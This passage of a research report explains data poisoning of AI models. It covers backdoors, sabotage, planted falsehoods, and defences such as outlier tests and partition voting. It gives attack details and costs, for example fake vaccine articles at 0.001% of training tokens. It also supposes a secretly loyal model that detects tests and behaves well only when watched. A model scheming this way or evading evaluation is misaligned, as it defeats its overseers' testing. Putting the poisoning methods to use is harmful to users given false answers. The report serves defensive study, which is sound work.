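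A planted false belief here means a specific falsehood that the model reliably repeats. A model trained on ACME's falsified announcement might always give the company's income as $3.5 billion. The answer would read as fluently as a true one, and asking again wouldn't expose the error.

Public examples of chatbots repeating planted falsehoods mostly involve search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a reporter who published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google's Gemini repeated the ranking within 24 hours. Training is an unlikely explanation, despite Schneier's title, because developers don't normally retrain and release a model within a day. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) similarly describes how forum users got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

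There is some evidence of planted material earlier in the training pipeline. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports state-adjacent propaganda in Common Crawl and signs that language models had absorbed it. Developers filter the archive before training, so the propaganda's presence there would not alone show that models had absorbed it.

### How flipped labels move a boundary

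Label flipping means changing the labels on training examples while leaving the examples themselves alone. A very simple spam filter shows how this causes errors. Suppose the filter scores each message by its number of sales phrases per hundred words, and its training data consists of twelve messages:

- six legitimate ones, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 (average 3);
- six spam ones, with scores of 7, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 11 (average 9).

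The filter puts its decision boundary halfway between the two averages, at 6, and treats anything above that as spam. An attacker relabels the two spam messages that score 7 as legitimate. The legitimate average rises to 32/8 = 4 and the spam average to 40/4 = 10, so the boundary moves to 7. A new spam message that scores 6.5 will reach the inbox.

How far the boundary moves depends on which labels the attacker flips. If the attacker had flipped the labels of the two messages that score 11, the averages would have been 5 and 8, and the boundary would have moved only to 6.5.

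In this classifier, the damage depends on the share of labels flipped, so the same number of flips does less when there is more clean data. With ten times as many messages and the same spread of scores, flipping two of the messages that score 7 would move the boundary from 6 to about 6.1, and the attacker would have to flip 20 to move it to 7.

A support vector machine instead places the boundary in the widest gap between the classes, so a few examples near the edge can matter more than all the others. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio and colleagues (2012) assume an attacker who knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. They acknowledge that knowing the data is generally unrealistic and present their analysis as a worst case.

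### The spam-filter experiments

An attacker can sabotage a spam filter without flipping any labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did this to SpamBayes, which had over 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker sends spam containing a huge list of ordinary words. The filter's owner correctly labels it as spam and retrains the filter, which then treats those words as signs of spam.

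SpamBayes starts from a score for each word *w*:

P(*w*) = N_H N_S(*w*) / [N_H N_S(*w*) + N_S N_H(*w*)].

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and N_S(*w*) and N_H(*w*) are the numbers that contain the word. A score near 1 indicates spam. Suppose the owner has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "turbine" appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Its score is 1/21, or about 0.05, and rises to about 0.83 after 101 attack messages containing the word. A more common word that appeared in 100 legitimate messages and five spam messages would also start at about 0.05, but the same attack would raise it only to about 0.51 because more legitimate messages contain it.

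Nelson and colleagues tested this on real email, using training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages when the word list came from online discussion groups. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The researchers judged the filter now useless to most people, who would have to search their spam folders for real mail.

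The 1% figure understates the attack's size because each message contained tens of thousands of words. Together, 204 of them held 6.4 to 7 times as many tokens as the entire original dataset, so 101 messages would have made up roughly three-quarters of all the text.

A second attack targeted a single message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants the spam filter to block a rival's bid. The contractor sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include, such as the rival's name and products. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message and sent 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 messages, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

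To detect attack messages, the researchers trained small filters with and without each suspect message and rejected any message that caused too many errors. In a preliminary test, this defence flagged every dictionary message and no ordinary spam. It could not pick out the messages aimed at a single bid, because their damage would appear only when the bid arrived.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested poisoning before Nelson and colleagues did. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they added common English words to spam in a 2004 experiment. The filter's precision, the share of messages it marked as spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The experiment predates the 2006 attack that Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first known poisoning. But the researchers altered the test messages as well as the training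 messages, so poisoned training may not explain the whole fall.

### Medical misinformation in training data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber, Yang and colleagues. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used to train language models.

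According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation, then made copies of The Pile in which this misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one field. Models trained on these copies produced more misinformation on the targeted topics, and more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted.

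The researchers then poisoned a smaller share of the training data. In a passage that Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes, they report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The 2,000 articles they needed cost $5 to generate, and harmful content increased by 4.8%.

TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose. That figure doesn't show the poison's effect without the clean model's error rate. If it comes from the same test as the 4.8% rise, and that rise is in percentage points, the clean model gave incorrect information in just over 2% of answers. If the rise is relative, the clean model's rate was already almost 7%, and the poison made little difference.

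None of these accounts explains who judged an answer harmful or what standard they used. An outdated treatment and a dangerous dose are both errors, but they are not equally harmful. So the figures are better evidence that the poison had an effect than of how many patients such a model would injure.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. One would expect this if a benchmark contains few questions on the poisoned topics, or if a model can answer multiple-choice questions correctly and still write something false in a longer answer. TechSpot reports that neither changing the prompts nor instruction tuning removed the problem.

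NYU Langone Health, where some of the researchers work, writes that they injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. That appears to be a mistake, because the researchers altered copies of The Pile, and TechSpot mentions LLaMA 2 only in an estimate of what a similar attack would cost. The researchers also placed the false articles directly in the dataset, so they didn't test whether the articles would have survived crawling and filtering. NYU Langone Health describes how an attacker might hide a fake study in a web page's invisible code, but says only that a crawler could collect it.

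Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of its training data. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the stated relationships with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. In *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, Halfacree quotes their result that the program captured 91.9% of harmful content. Because the check uses only the output, it works with any model and doesn't require knowing how the falsehood got in.

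The 91.9% is the share of harmful content that the check caught, and these accounts don't include its false alarm rate. Suppose a hospital's assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 70 are harmful. The check would catch about 64. If it also flagged 10% of the harmless answers, staff would have to review 93 false alarms. The check would also need a graph that doctors keep up to date, since an old graph might not include a true statement about a new treatment.

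### Poisoning as protest

Banerjee and Aarne think states currently have little reason to sabotage AI systems, but expect this to change as AI becomes important to weapons. Some private individuals already want to damage models and openly say why.

Artists object that image generators imitate their style, were trained on their work without consent and threaten their jobs. They can use a tool called Nightshade to make subtle changes to their pictures before posting them. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to associate a prompt with the wrong kind of image. This is data poisoning even though the artists own the pictures, as it is when website owners hide text on their own sites to mislead scrapers.

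*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fewer than 100 poisoned images corrupted what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a prompt. Other research found that altering images to protect them works less well when a developer adapts the training method or merely enlarges the images first. People downloaded Nightshade, an image-poisoning tool, 250,000 times in the five days after its release. That shows strong interest, but not how many altered images entered a training set or whether any commercial model got worse.

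Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, aims to degrade models' general performance. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, explains that it gives website owners hidden links that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code containing logic errors and other bugs. The project's statement calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and declares an intention to damage it. An anonymous source told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies.

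The organisers hope to damage models. Zhang and colleagues measured some of the steps that would have to come first:

- **Faults in the output.** They examined code samples from Poison Fountain by hand and found invented facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of them. The other third would do little harm.
- **Survival through filters.** A public pipeline for preparing code datasets kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. It checks format and structure, not whether the code works.
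- **Presence in archives.** Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that served Poison Fountain's output or that of crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. One tarpit page had also entered FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

These figures show that faulty text can get through, but they don't show that a model trained on it writes worse code. A company may also have stricter private filters. For instance, it could run code samples and discard those that fail, although a program can run without errors and still give the wrong result.

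Objectors argue that developers took their work without asking or paying, and that poison harms only those who take it. Instead of poisoning their work, website owners can block AI crawlers, as more than a million customers of the web-services company Cloudflare had done by July 2025. But blocking works only if the owner can identify the crawler or its operator obeys the rules. Neither blocking nor poison planted now affects copies already made.

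Developers can object that poisoning also harms people who scraped nothing. A programmer who relies on faulty generated code may have no connection to the company that trained the model, and a university group using a public dataset may lack the means to clean it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of this collateral damage. The objection is stronger against Poison Fountain, which aims to damage models as widely as possible, than against artists who alter only their own pictures.

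### Does sabotage need a larger share than a backdoor?

We have good reason to expect this because clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger but includes many ordinary inputs. Each genuine example of those inputs counteracts the poison, as in the label-flipping example.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan work out how quickly general damage should shrink as the poisoned share, ε, gets smaller. Training on a mixture minimises

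L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ),

where L measures error and θ stands for the model's parameters. In the simplest case, a little poison moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model started at the lowest point of its error curve, where the curve is flat, so a small move of distance *d* adds an error proportional to *d*². The damage is therefore proportional to ε², and a tenfold cut in the share reduces it a hundredfold. If that were the whole story, tiny amounts of poison would do almost nothing.

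When the researchers poisoned real language models, the damage instead followed

Δ ≈ C ε^*a*,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and C and *a* are fitted constants. The exponent *a* was not a whole number.

Their explanation is that some of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples, and a model that stays sensitive to those is also more sensitive to poison. They show this in a simplified model where *q* describes how quickly extreme examples become rare. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the amount of data grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/*q* when data is plentiful. With *q* at 4, these are about 0.67 and 1.5, so a tenfold cut in the poisoned share would reduce the damage about fivefold in the first case and 32-fold in the second. Plentiful clean data helps, but less than the simplest theory predicts.

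The researchers poisoned a larger share of the data than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure overall degradation. Their law may not hold when only 0.001% of the data is poisoned. The next table compares results from sabotage studies with those for the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues installed using 250 documents.

| Study | Poisoned share | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues, spam filter | 1% of messages, roughly three-quarters of the text | Filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail |
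| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | 0.001% of tokens | Harmful content rose by 4.8% |
| Graf and colleagues, company preference | 0.001% of tokens | Preference for the attacker's company rose from 52.5% to 63.7% |
| Souly and colleagues, backdoor in the largest model | 0.00016% of tokens | Trigger produced gibberish |

The sabotage studies used a larger share of poisoned data and produced a weaker effect, which fits the argument about contradiction. But the vaccine attack's share was only about six times the backdoor's, and the table doesn't give the minimum that would work for either. The studies also measured different things, so the comparison is rough.

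The damage to one subject may depend on the poison's share of the material on that subject rather than its share of the whole dataset, because genuine pages on other subjects don't contradict the false claims. An average topic in the medical study had about 230,000 references in The Pile. If each of the 2,000 false articles counts as one reference, they would make up nearly 1% of the material on such a topic, around a thousand times their share of all tokens. A high share of the relevant material could also explain how fewer than 100 pictures can corrupt one prompt in an image generator, if the training set contains few pictures that match that prompt.

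It is less clear how the number of poisoned articles needed grows with the dataset. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, which trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate depends on the share having to stay constant. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned example. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models by Bowen and colleagues, in which larger models more quickly learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poison.

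The evidence also conflicts on whether the effect lasts through instruction tuning, which didn't repair the medical models but removed most of the company preference in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The two studies planted different kinds of claims in different models, and either difference could explain the conflict.

No published experiment seems to have varied the clean data while keeping the number of false articles constant. As with backdoors, a researcher could add accurate articles about vaccines to one model's data and the same amount of text on other subjects to another's. If only the vaccine articles weakened the attack, a larger dataset would help only when the added text included accurate material on the targeted subject.

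## Cases between backdoor and sabotage

Some attacks fit the definitions of both a backdoor and sabotage, and others fit neither well. Researchers classify these cases differently, partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

### Three classifications

OWASP classifies attacks by the inputs they affect. A backdoor produces unwanted responses to specific inputs, while sabotage produces them for regular inputs. For example, a backdoored fraud detector could approve any payment of one particular amount.

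Vassilev and colleagues describe three kinds of data poisoning for systems that classify or predict. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at nearly everything, so that people can't rely on it. Targeted poisoning changes the output for a few inputs the attacker chose in advance. Backdoor poisoning relies on a trigger and is the only kind that requires the attacker to control data both during training and when the model is in use.

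Banerjee and Aarne classify attacks by their effect. Sabotage makes a model less capable or less efficient, whereas subversion makes it serve the attacker. They list three forms of subversion: political bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would scheme for the attacker in many situations without a trigger. They believe current models are not capable of this.

The word "targeted" is especially confusing because sources use it differently. OWASP uses "targeted data poisoning" as another name for a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues normally use "targeted" for attacks without a trigger, but in their chapter on generative AI they apply it to an attack that makes a model write bad summaries when a query contains a trigger word. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a targeted attack on a classifier aims at a specific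 label, while an untargeted one succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The review notes that these two categories don't cover every case in which a model writes text.

Sources classify planted political bias differently. Suppose an attacker fills a training set with articles praising one government, and the model then praises that government whenever someone asks about its policies. Under OWASP's definition, this is sabotage, because people ask such questions in ordinary use. Banerjee and Aarne call it subversion, because the model promotes the attacker's views and may be as capable as before.

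The bias doesn't fit neatly into the three kinds Vassilev and colleagues describe either. The model still works well on other subjects, there is no trigger, and people ask about politics in too many ways for an attacker to choose each question in advance. The closest match is subpopulation poisoning, which they discuss alongside targeted attacks. It affects a whole group of similar inputs and requires a number of poisoned examples proportional to the group's size.

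### A trigger that produces gibberish

Souly and colleagues installed a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish. OWASP and Vassilev and colleagues would both classify it as a backdoor because it needs a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne also cite it as a backdoor, which would make it subversion. But they define sabotage as the loss of a capability, and a model that writes nonsense has lost one.

An attacker can also benefit from making a model produce nonsense. A company could put the trigger on its own web pages to stop a rival's assistant from summarising them. Banerjee and Aarne give a similar example of a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker, then malfunctions. The drone fails when the enemy wants it to, so an attack can be both sabotage and subversion in their sense.

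### A trigger that is a common word

Suppose an attacker trains a shop's assistant to give wrong answers whenever a message contains the word "refund". If the shop receives 5,000 messages a day and 2% of them contain the word, about 100 messages a day will activate the backdoor by accident. The attack is a backdoor because the assistant gives wrong answers only when the trigger is present, but it is also sabotage because it affects customers sending ordinary messages.

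In a case like this, reporting how often ordinary inputs activate the behaviour is more useful than arguing over whether to call it a backdoor or sabotage. A tester can also replace "refund" with "money back" to check what the model is responding to. If the answers become correct, the word is the trigger, but if they stay wrong, the model is probably responding to the subject.

*A Systematic Review* notes that attackers have moved from using fixed words as triggers to using concepts. No sharp line separates a backdoor whose trigger is a subject from sabotage that affects only that subject.

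An ordinary task can also activate the behaviour. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) showed this in *PoisonForge* with 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus ten poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned answer included a year, animal, place or name chosen by the attacker. Some versions of the attack used the same word every time, and others used any member of a category, such as any Central American country.

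In the poem test, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of answers on average. In 11 of the 12 models, the most effective version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. Repeating the word five times in each poisoned example roughly doubled the success rate compared with using it once. On other tasks, the planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average.

Sun and colleagues distinguish this case from a backdoor because nobody has to add anything to the request. It counts as sabotage in this report because asking for a poem is normal, but it affects a narrower range of requests than the "refund" backdoor might.

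### One chosen input, with no trigger

An attacker may want a model to misclassify a single input, such as the photograph that Carlini and colleagues targeted or the rival's bid in the spam-filter experiment. This would probably count as a backdoor under OWASP's definition, because it affects a specific input. Vassilev and colleagues would call it targeted poisoning. Blocking the bid serves the attacker, so it resembles subversion, but it matches none of the three forms that Banerjee and Aarne list.

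It makes sense to keep "targeted poisoning" as a separate term for attacks on chosen inputs without a trigger. If the photograph counted as its own trigger, any error that affects only certain inputs would be a backdoor, and "backdoor" would lose most of its meaning. An attacker with a backdoor can also add the trigger to new inputs after the model is in use, whereas one who has poisoned a model against a single photograph can't redirect the attack, but doesn't need access to the photograph when the model processes it.

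Vassilev and colleagues describe a real attack whose target was broader than a single input but narrower than a whole subject. The attackers wanted the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal to misclassify one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. They submitted many similar versions of that ransomware to the service.

### A document that blocks one answer

Someone can plant a document that stops an assistant from answering a particular question. Because the question is ordinary, this is a very narrow kind of sabotage under OWASP's definition. Neither of Banerjee and Aarne's categories applies, because they describe changes to a model and the planted document doesn't change the model.

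Vassilev and colleagues classify retrieval poisoning as indirect prompt injection, although they also speak of "knowledge base poisoning" when an attacker plants documents in a RAG collection. Within prompt injection, they count blocking a specific capability as an attack on availability, but planting false answers in a RAG collection as an attack on integrity. Two documents aimed at the same question could therefore fall into different categories if one prevents an answer and the other changes it.

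### When the behaviour appears and what it does

These disagreements arise because the classifications mix when the unwanted behaviour appears with what it does. These examples show that the two can vary independently.

| When the behaviour appears | The model fails | The model serves the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| On most inputs | An assistant makes more mistakes on every subject | A secret loyalty, which is still hypothetical |
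| On one subject or task | A medical assistant gives wrong drug doses | A chatbot praises one government |
| On one chosen input | An assistant can't answer a particular question | A spam filter blocks a rival's bid |
| Only with a trigger | A model writes gibberish | An agent sends the user's credentials to the attacker |

The columns can overlap because the attacker may want a failure, as in the drone example. The rows range from common to rare, but a common trigger can affect more inputs than an attack on an obscure subject.

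This report defines backdoors and sabotage by when the behaviour appears, as OWASP does. This is more practical for testing, because a tester can measure how often a behaviour occurs without knowing the attacker's motive. The effect of the behaviour matters more for judging harm, since an operator might tolerate occasional gibberish but not a single leaked password.

### Is sabotage easier to detect?

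OWASP argues that sabotage is relatively easy to detect because it affects regular inputs, which tests normally include. Backdoors are hard to detect because a model has no code to review, people can't interpret its parameters, and tests rarely include the trigger.

Vassilev and colleagues agree that ordinary performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning, but add that preventing an attack may be better than discovering it after training. Banerjee and Aarne say much the same about detecting lost capability, and consider political bias easy to find by repeatedly asking the model about sensitive topics.

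The argument depends on three assumptions: the tests include the affected inputs, they measure the quality that the attacker damaged, and the tester has a sound baseline for comparison. All three usually hold for general degradation, but any of them can fail when the damage is narrow.

**The tests include the affected inputs.** People use chatbots for so many purposes that a test set may leave out the subject an attacker chose. A defender can list subjects and test each one. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses 4,229 prompts covering 141 tasks to audit for task-level poisoning. The auditor doesn't need to know which task the attacker chose, but that task must be on the list.

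The best support for OWASP's argument is that a defender can list tasks covering many of the ordinary subjects an attacker might choose, but only a tiny fraction of the possible trigger phrases. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases.

**Standard benchmarks may not measure the damaged quality.** The poisoned medical models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, even though they produced more harmful content. In *PoisonForge*, the scores of the poisoned models differed from those of the originals by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.4 points on any of three benchmarks. Multiple-choice questions don't test for changes in free-form writing, such as a model repeatedly mentioning Guatemala in its poems.

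The remedy is to add tests for other qualities. Banerjee and Aarne mention that OpenAI and Anthropic have built tests for political bias, and that the US State Department has one for narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. But someone has to think of each quality before testing for it, and people disagree more about what counts as politically neutral than about whether a drug dose is correct.

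**The tester needs a sound baseline.** An error rate alone doesn't show poisoning, because clean models make mistakes too. Differences from an earlier version of the model don't show it either, because harmless training also changes a model's answers. In *PoisonForge*, the poisoned models had been fine-tuned and the originals had not, so the fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the benchmark differences. The earlier version may also contain the same poison. The *Localize-and-Detect* audit ignores any content that already appears in the base model's answers, so it would miss a bias that was present before fine-tuning.

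Developers can save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each predicts clean text. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for detecting direct changes to parameters, which cause a sudden loss of performance. It is less helpful against poison spread evenly through the data, because each copy may be only slightly worse than the one before.

A tester can check factual claims against a reliable record, without a clean model. For example, a company's official filings are enough to check whether an assistant states the company's income correctly. No such record exists for a preference between two car makers, so the tester would have to train a comparison model on data they trust.

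### How often a test meets the behaviour

Suppose a fraction *q* of test inputs activates the unwanted behaviour. The chance that one randomly chosen input does not activate it is 1 − *q*. For *n* independent tests, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

The table gives the results for 10,000 tests.

| Share of inputs that activate the behaviour | Average number of activations | Chance of at least one |
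|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | Almost certain |

If the behaviour affects a fraction *q* of inputs, a tester needs about 3/*q* tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is 300 tests if it affects one input in 100, and 3 million if it affects one in a million.

The value of *q* depends on the test set, not on what users send. If 1% of users ask for poems but a benchmark contains only multiple-choice questions, *q* is zero for an attack on poems, and adding more multiple-choice questions won't reveal the attack. *q* is also zero for a backdoor whose trigger appears nowhere in the tests.

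### Recognising the behaviour

Meeting the behaviour is only useful if someone recognises it. Suppose the tester recognises it with probability *r* each time it appears. The chance of at least one recognition is

P = 1 − (1 − *qr*)^*n*.

If a tester tries 10,000 inputs and a planted falsehood affects 1% of them, the tester will see about 100 false answers. But if each one reads so naturally that the tester has a one in 1,000 chance of noticing it, the chance of catching at least one is about 9.5%. A backdoor trigger that appears in one input in 10,000 and always produces gibberish has a 63% chance of being found in the same test, because any tester who sees gibberish will recognise it. In this example, the backdoor is easier to find than the sabotage, which is the opposite of what OWASP's argument implies.

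A tester can also look for a pattern across many answers. The medical assistant that gets drug doses wrong loses only 0.4 percentage points of overall accuracy. In a test of 10,000 questions with an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the tester could easily dismiss the fall as chance. But among the 100 questions about doses, the number of correct answers would drop from about 90 to 50, which is hard to miss.

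Grouping test results by subject makes narrow sabotage much easier to recognise. It does little to reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the tests, because every group will look normal.

A model with a secret loyalty would be harder to catch than either calculation suggests, because the tests would no longer be independent. If the model could detect when it was being tested, it could behave well in all 10,000 tests. The absence of a test would then act as a trigger, so this supposedly trigger-free attack would work like a backdoor.

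### Does the entry point limit the outcome?

For poisoned training data, the entry point doesn't by itself determine the outcome. If an attacker makes the same change to a file at the supplier, in transit or in storage, the model trains on the same data and learns the same thing. The table shows which combinations of entry point and outcome researchers have demonstrated.

| Entry point | Backdoor | Sabotage |
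|---|---|---|
| At the source | Simulated, with poisoned documents placed directly in pretraining data | Simulated, with false medical claims and company preferences; also attempted in real attacks |
| At the supplier | Demonstrated, with poisoned agent traces | Demonstrated, with planted content in creative writing |
| In transit | No experiment found | No experiment found |
| During storage and preprocessing | Demonstrated, with altered images and malicious augmentation | Demonstrated only by reordering genuine data, which is code tampering |
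| Through retrieved documents | Possible in principle, if a document ranks highly only for questions containing a rare phrase | Demonstrated, with false passages and documents that block answers |

The gaps probably reflect what researchers have chosen to test. An experiment on poisoning in transit would mostly repeat one on a supplier's file, because the poison's route into the data doesn't affect how the model trains on it. Most demonstrations also assume that the poison reaches the data. *PoisonForge*, for example, assumes that a developer downloads an unvetted dataset. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) assumes that an outside contributor can poison 3% of a fine-tuning set and change the labels.

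The entry point affects how much the attacker controls. A labelling contractor can change labels, but someone who buys an expired domain can change only the images at its URLs. An insider can see the rest of the dataset and adjust the poison to suit it. Someone who posts comments on web pages can't be sure that a crawler will collect them. These differences affect how difficult and reliable an attack is, but they don't rule out either a backdoor or sabotage.

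An attacker is more limited when poisoning retrieved documents. A planted document affects only the questions for which the retriever selects it. Blocking one answer is therefore much easier than making an assistant worse at everything, which would require planting documents for a very large number of questions.

The real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe all entered at the source. Besides Tay and VirusTotal, they report several large efforts around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Attackers sent millions of emails to change what the filter learned, so that it would miss malicious messages they sent later. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders submitted, so the attackers didn't need to break into a supplier or a developer's computers.

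## Detecting poisoned data and repairing poisoned models

A developer can look for poison in the data before training or for its effects in the finished model. Comparing hashes with those of a trusted copy reveals altered items, and supplier records can show which items came from a source that later proved bad. If the poison was there from the start and nobody suspects its source, the developer has to judge each item by its content or by its effect on a model.

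### Statistical tests on training data

An outlier test flags items that differ greatly from the rest. A program measures some property of each item, such as its length or how unusual its wording is, and calculates

z = (*x* − μ) / σ,

where *x* is the item's value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values usually vary. If product reviews average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, a 200-word review scores 5. The test works only if poisoned items look unusual. An attacker can defeat it by writing fluent text of ordinary length, and clean data contains many oddities of its own, such as poems and rare languages.

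The spectral signature method examines how a model processes the items instead of how they look. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, runs each item through it and records the activations, the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. The program then finds the direction *v* in which the activations of one class vary most, and gives each item the score

s(*x*) = [(h(*x*) − μ) · *v*]²,

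where h(*x*) is the item's activations and μ is now their average for the class. The developer removes the items with the highest scores.

This method assumes that the trigger shifts all poisoned items' activations in the same direction, and that this shift is a main source of variation. If a share ε of items shifts by a distance δ, the variance in that direction grows by about ε(1 − ε)δ². Suppose the natural variance is 1 and δ is 10. Poisoning 5% of the items adds 4.75, which is easy to find. Poisoning 250 items out of 260 million adds only about 0.0001, so the method would probably remove unusual clean items instead.

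Activation clustering uses the same numbers but sorts each class into two groups. In OWASP's missile example, real aircraft and houses with white crosses are both labelled "fighter plane". The model recognises the aircraft by their shape and the houses by the cross, so their activations may form separate clusters. But a clean class can also split in two, for instance into jets and propeller planes, and a few poisoned pictures may not form a cluster. The method is harder to apply to pretraining text, which has no labelled classes to divide.

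Influence estimates start from a bad answer and look for the training items that contributed to it. The exact way to do this is to retrain the model without each item in turn, much as Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without a suspect message. For larger models, a common approximation is

I(*z*, *x*) = −∇L(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

This estimates how the model's error L on a test input *x* would change if training item *z* counted slightly more. ∇L is the gradient of the error, and H is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 13 billion parameters, H would have about 170 billion billion entries, so developers have to approximate it too.

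The estimate also assumes that single items have a measurable effect. If 250 documents all teach the same behaviour, removing one may change almost nothing. The developer also needs a bad answer to start from, which a backdoor won't produce until someone finds the trigger.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a dataset contains 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A detector catches all 250 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean documents. That produces about 260,000 false alarms, so the share of flags that are correct is

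250 / (250 + 260,000) ≈ 0.00096,

or fewer than one in a thousand. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need more than 4,300 hours. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million.

A second detector could check the flagged documents. If it also caught all the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about 260 false alarms would remain, and nearly half of the flags would be correct. However, this result requires the two detectors to make unrelated mistakes. If both react to odd formatting, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

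The developer could also discard every flagged document without reading it. This would remove only 0.1% of the dataset, so the false alarms matter much less than they seem to. The main danger is that they may be concentrated in unusual but valuable material, such as minority languages. The developer also wouldn't learn whether an attack took place.

A filter used this way doesn't have to be perfect, because removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents could leave too few to install a backdoor.

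Base rates are less of a problem in small datasets. Among 4,000 agent traces, 100 of them poisoned, the same detector would raise about four false alarms. Recognising the poison is the harder task there. Boisvert and colleagues found that off-the-shelf detectors missed most of the poisoned traces they were given.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

A partition defence limits the damage from poisoned data without having to find it. In the version Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, the developer splits the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each and takes the answer with the most votes. Each item belongs to only one part, so adding one poisoned item can change at most one model's vote.

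Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 31 vote for "house", 14 for "fighter plane" and 5 for other classes. Each poisoned item can at most move one vote from "house" to "fighter plane", which narrows the gap by two. After eight such changes, "house" still wins by 23 to 22, but a ninth would reverse the result. Eight added items therefore cannot change the answer for this picture, whatever they contain.

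In general, if the winner has *n₁* votes and the runner-up has *n₂*, the answer is safe against *r* poisoned items as long as

*n₁* − *n₂* > 2*r*.

The program must assign each item to a part using only that item's content. Otherwise, inserting one item might move others to different parts and change several models. An item that an attacker alters may also move to a different part, so an alteration counts as a deletion and an insertion.

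The method is expensive for large language models. Protection against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and so at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting 260 billion training tokens among them would give each about 519 million, far too few to train a 13-billion-parameter model well. Giving each model a separate full-sized dataset would require 501 times as much text and training compute. Every answer would also require running all 501 models, and it isn't obvious how to count votes when each one writes a different paragraph.

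A developer could apply the method to fine-tuning alone by training a separate copy of one base model on each part of a small dataset. This takes much less compute, but the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. If the base model has a backdoor, every copy inherits it, and the copies may all vote the same way.

### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues reported on, began in 2020 and focused on finding backdoors in finished models. Its test teams trained clean and backdoored models, kept some of them hidden, and ran other teams' detectors on the hidden ones. The detectors used two main approaches.

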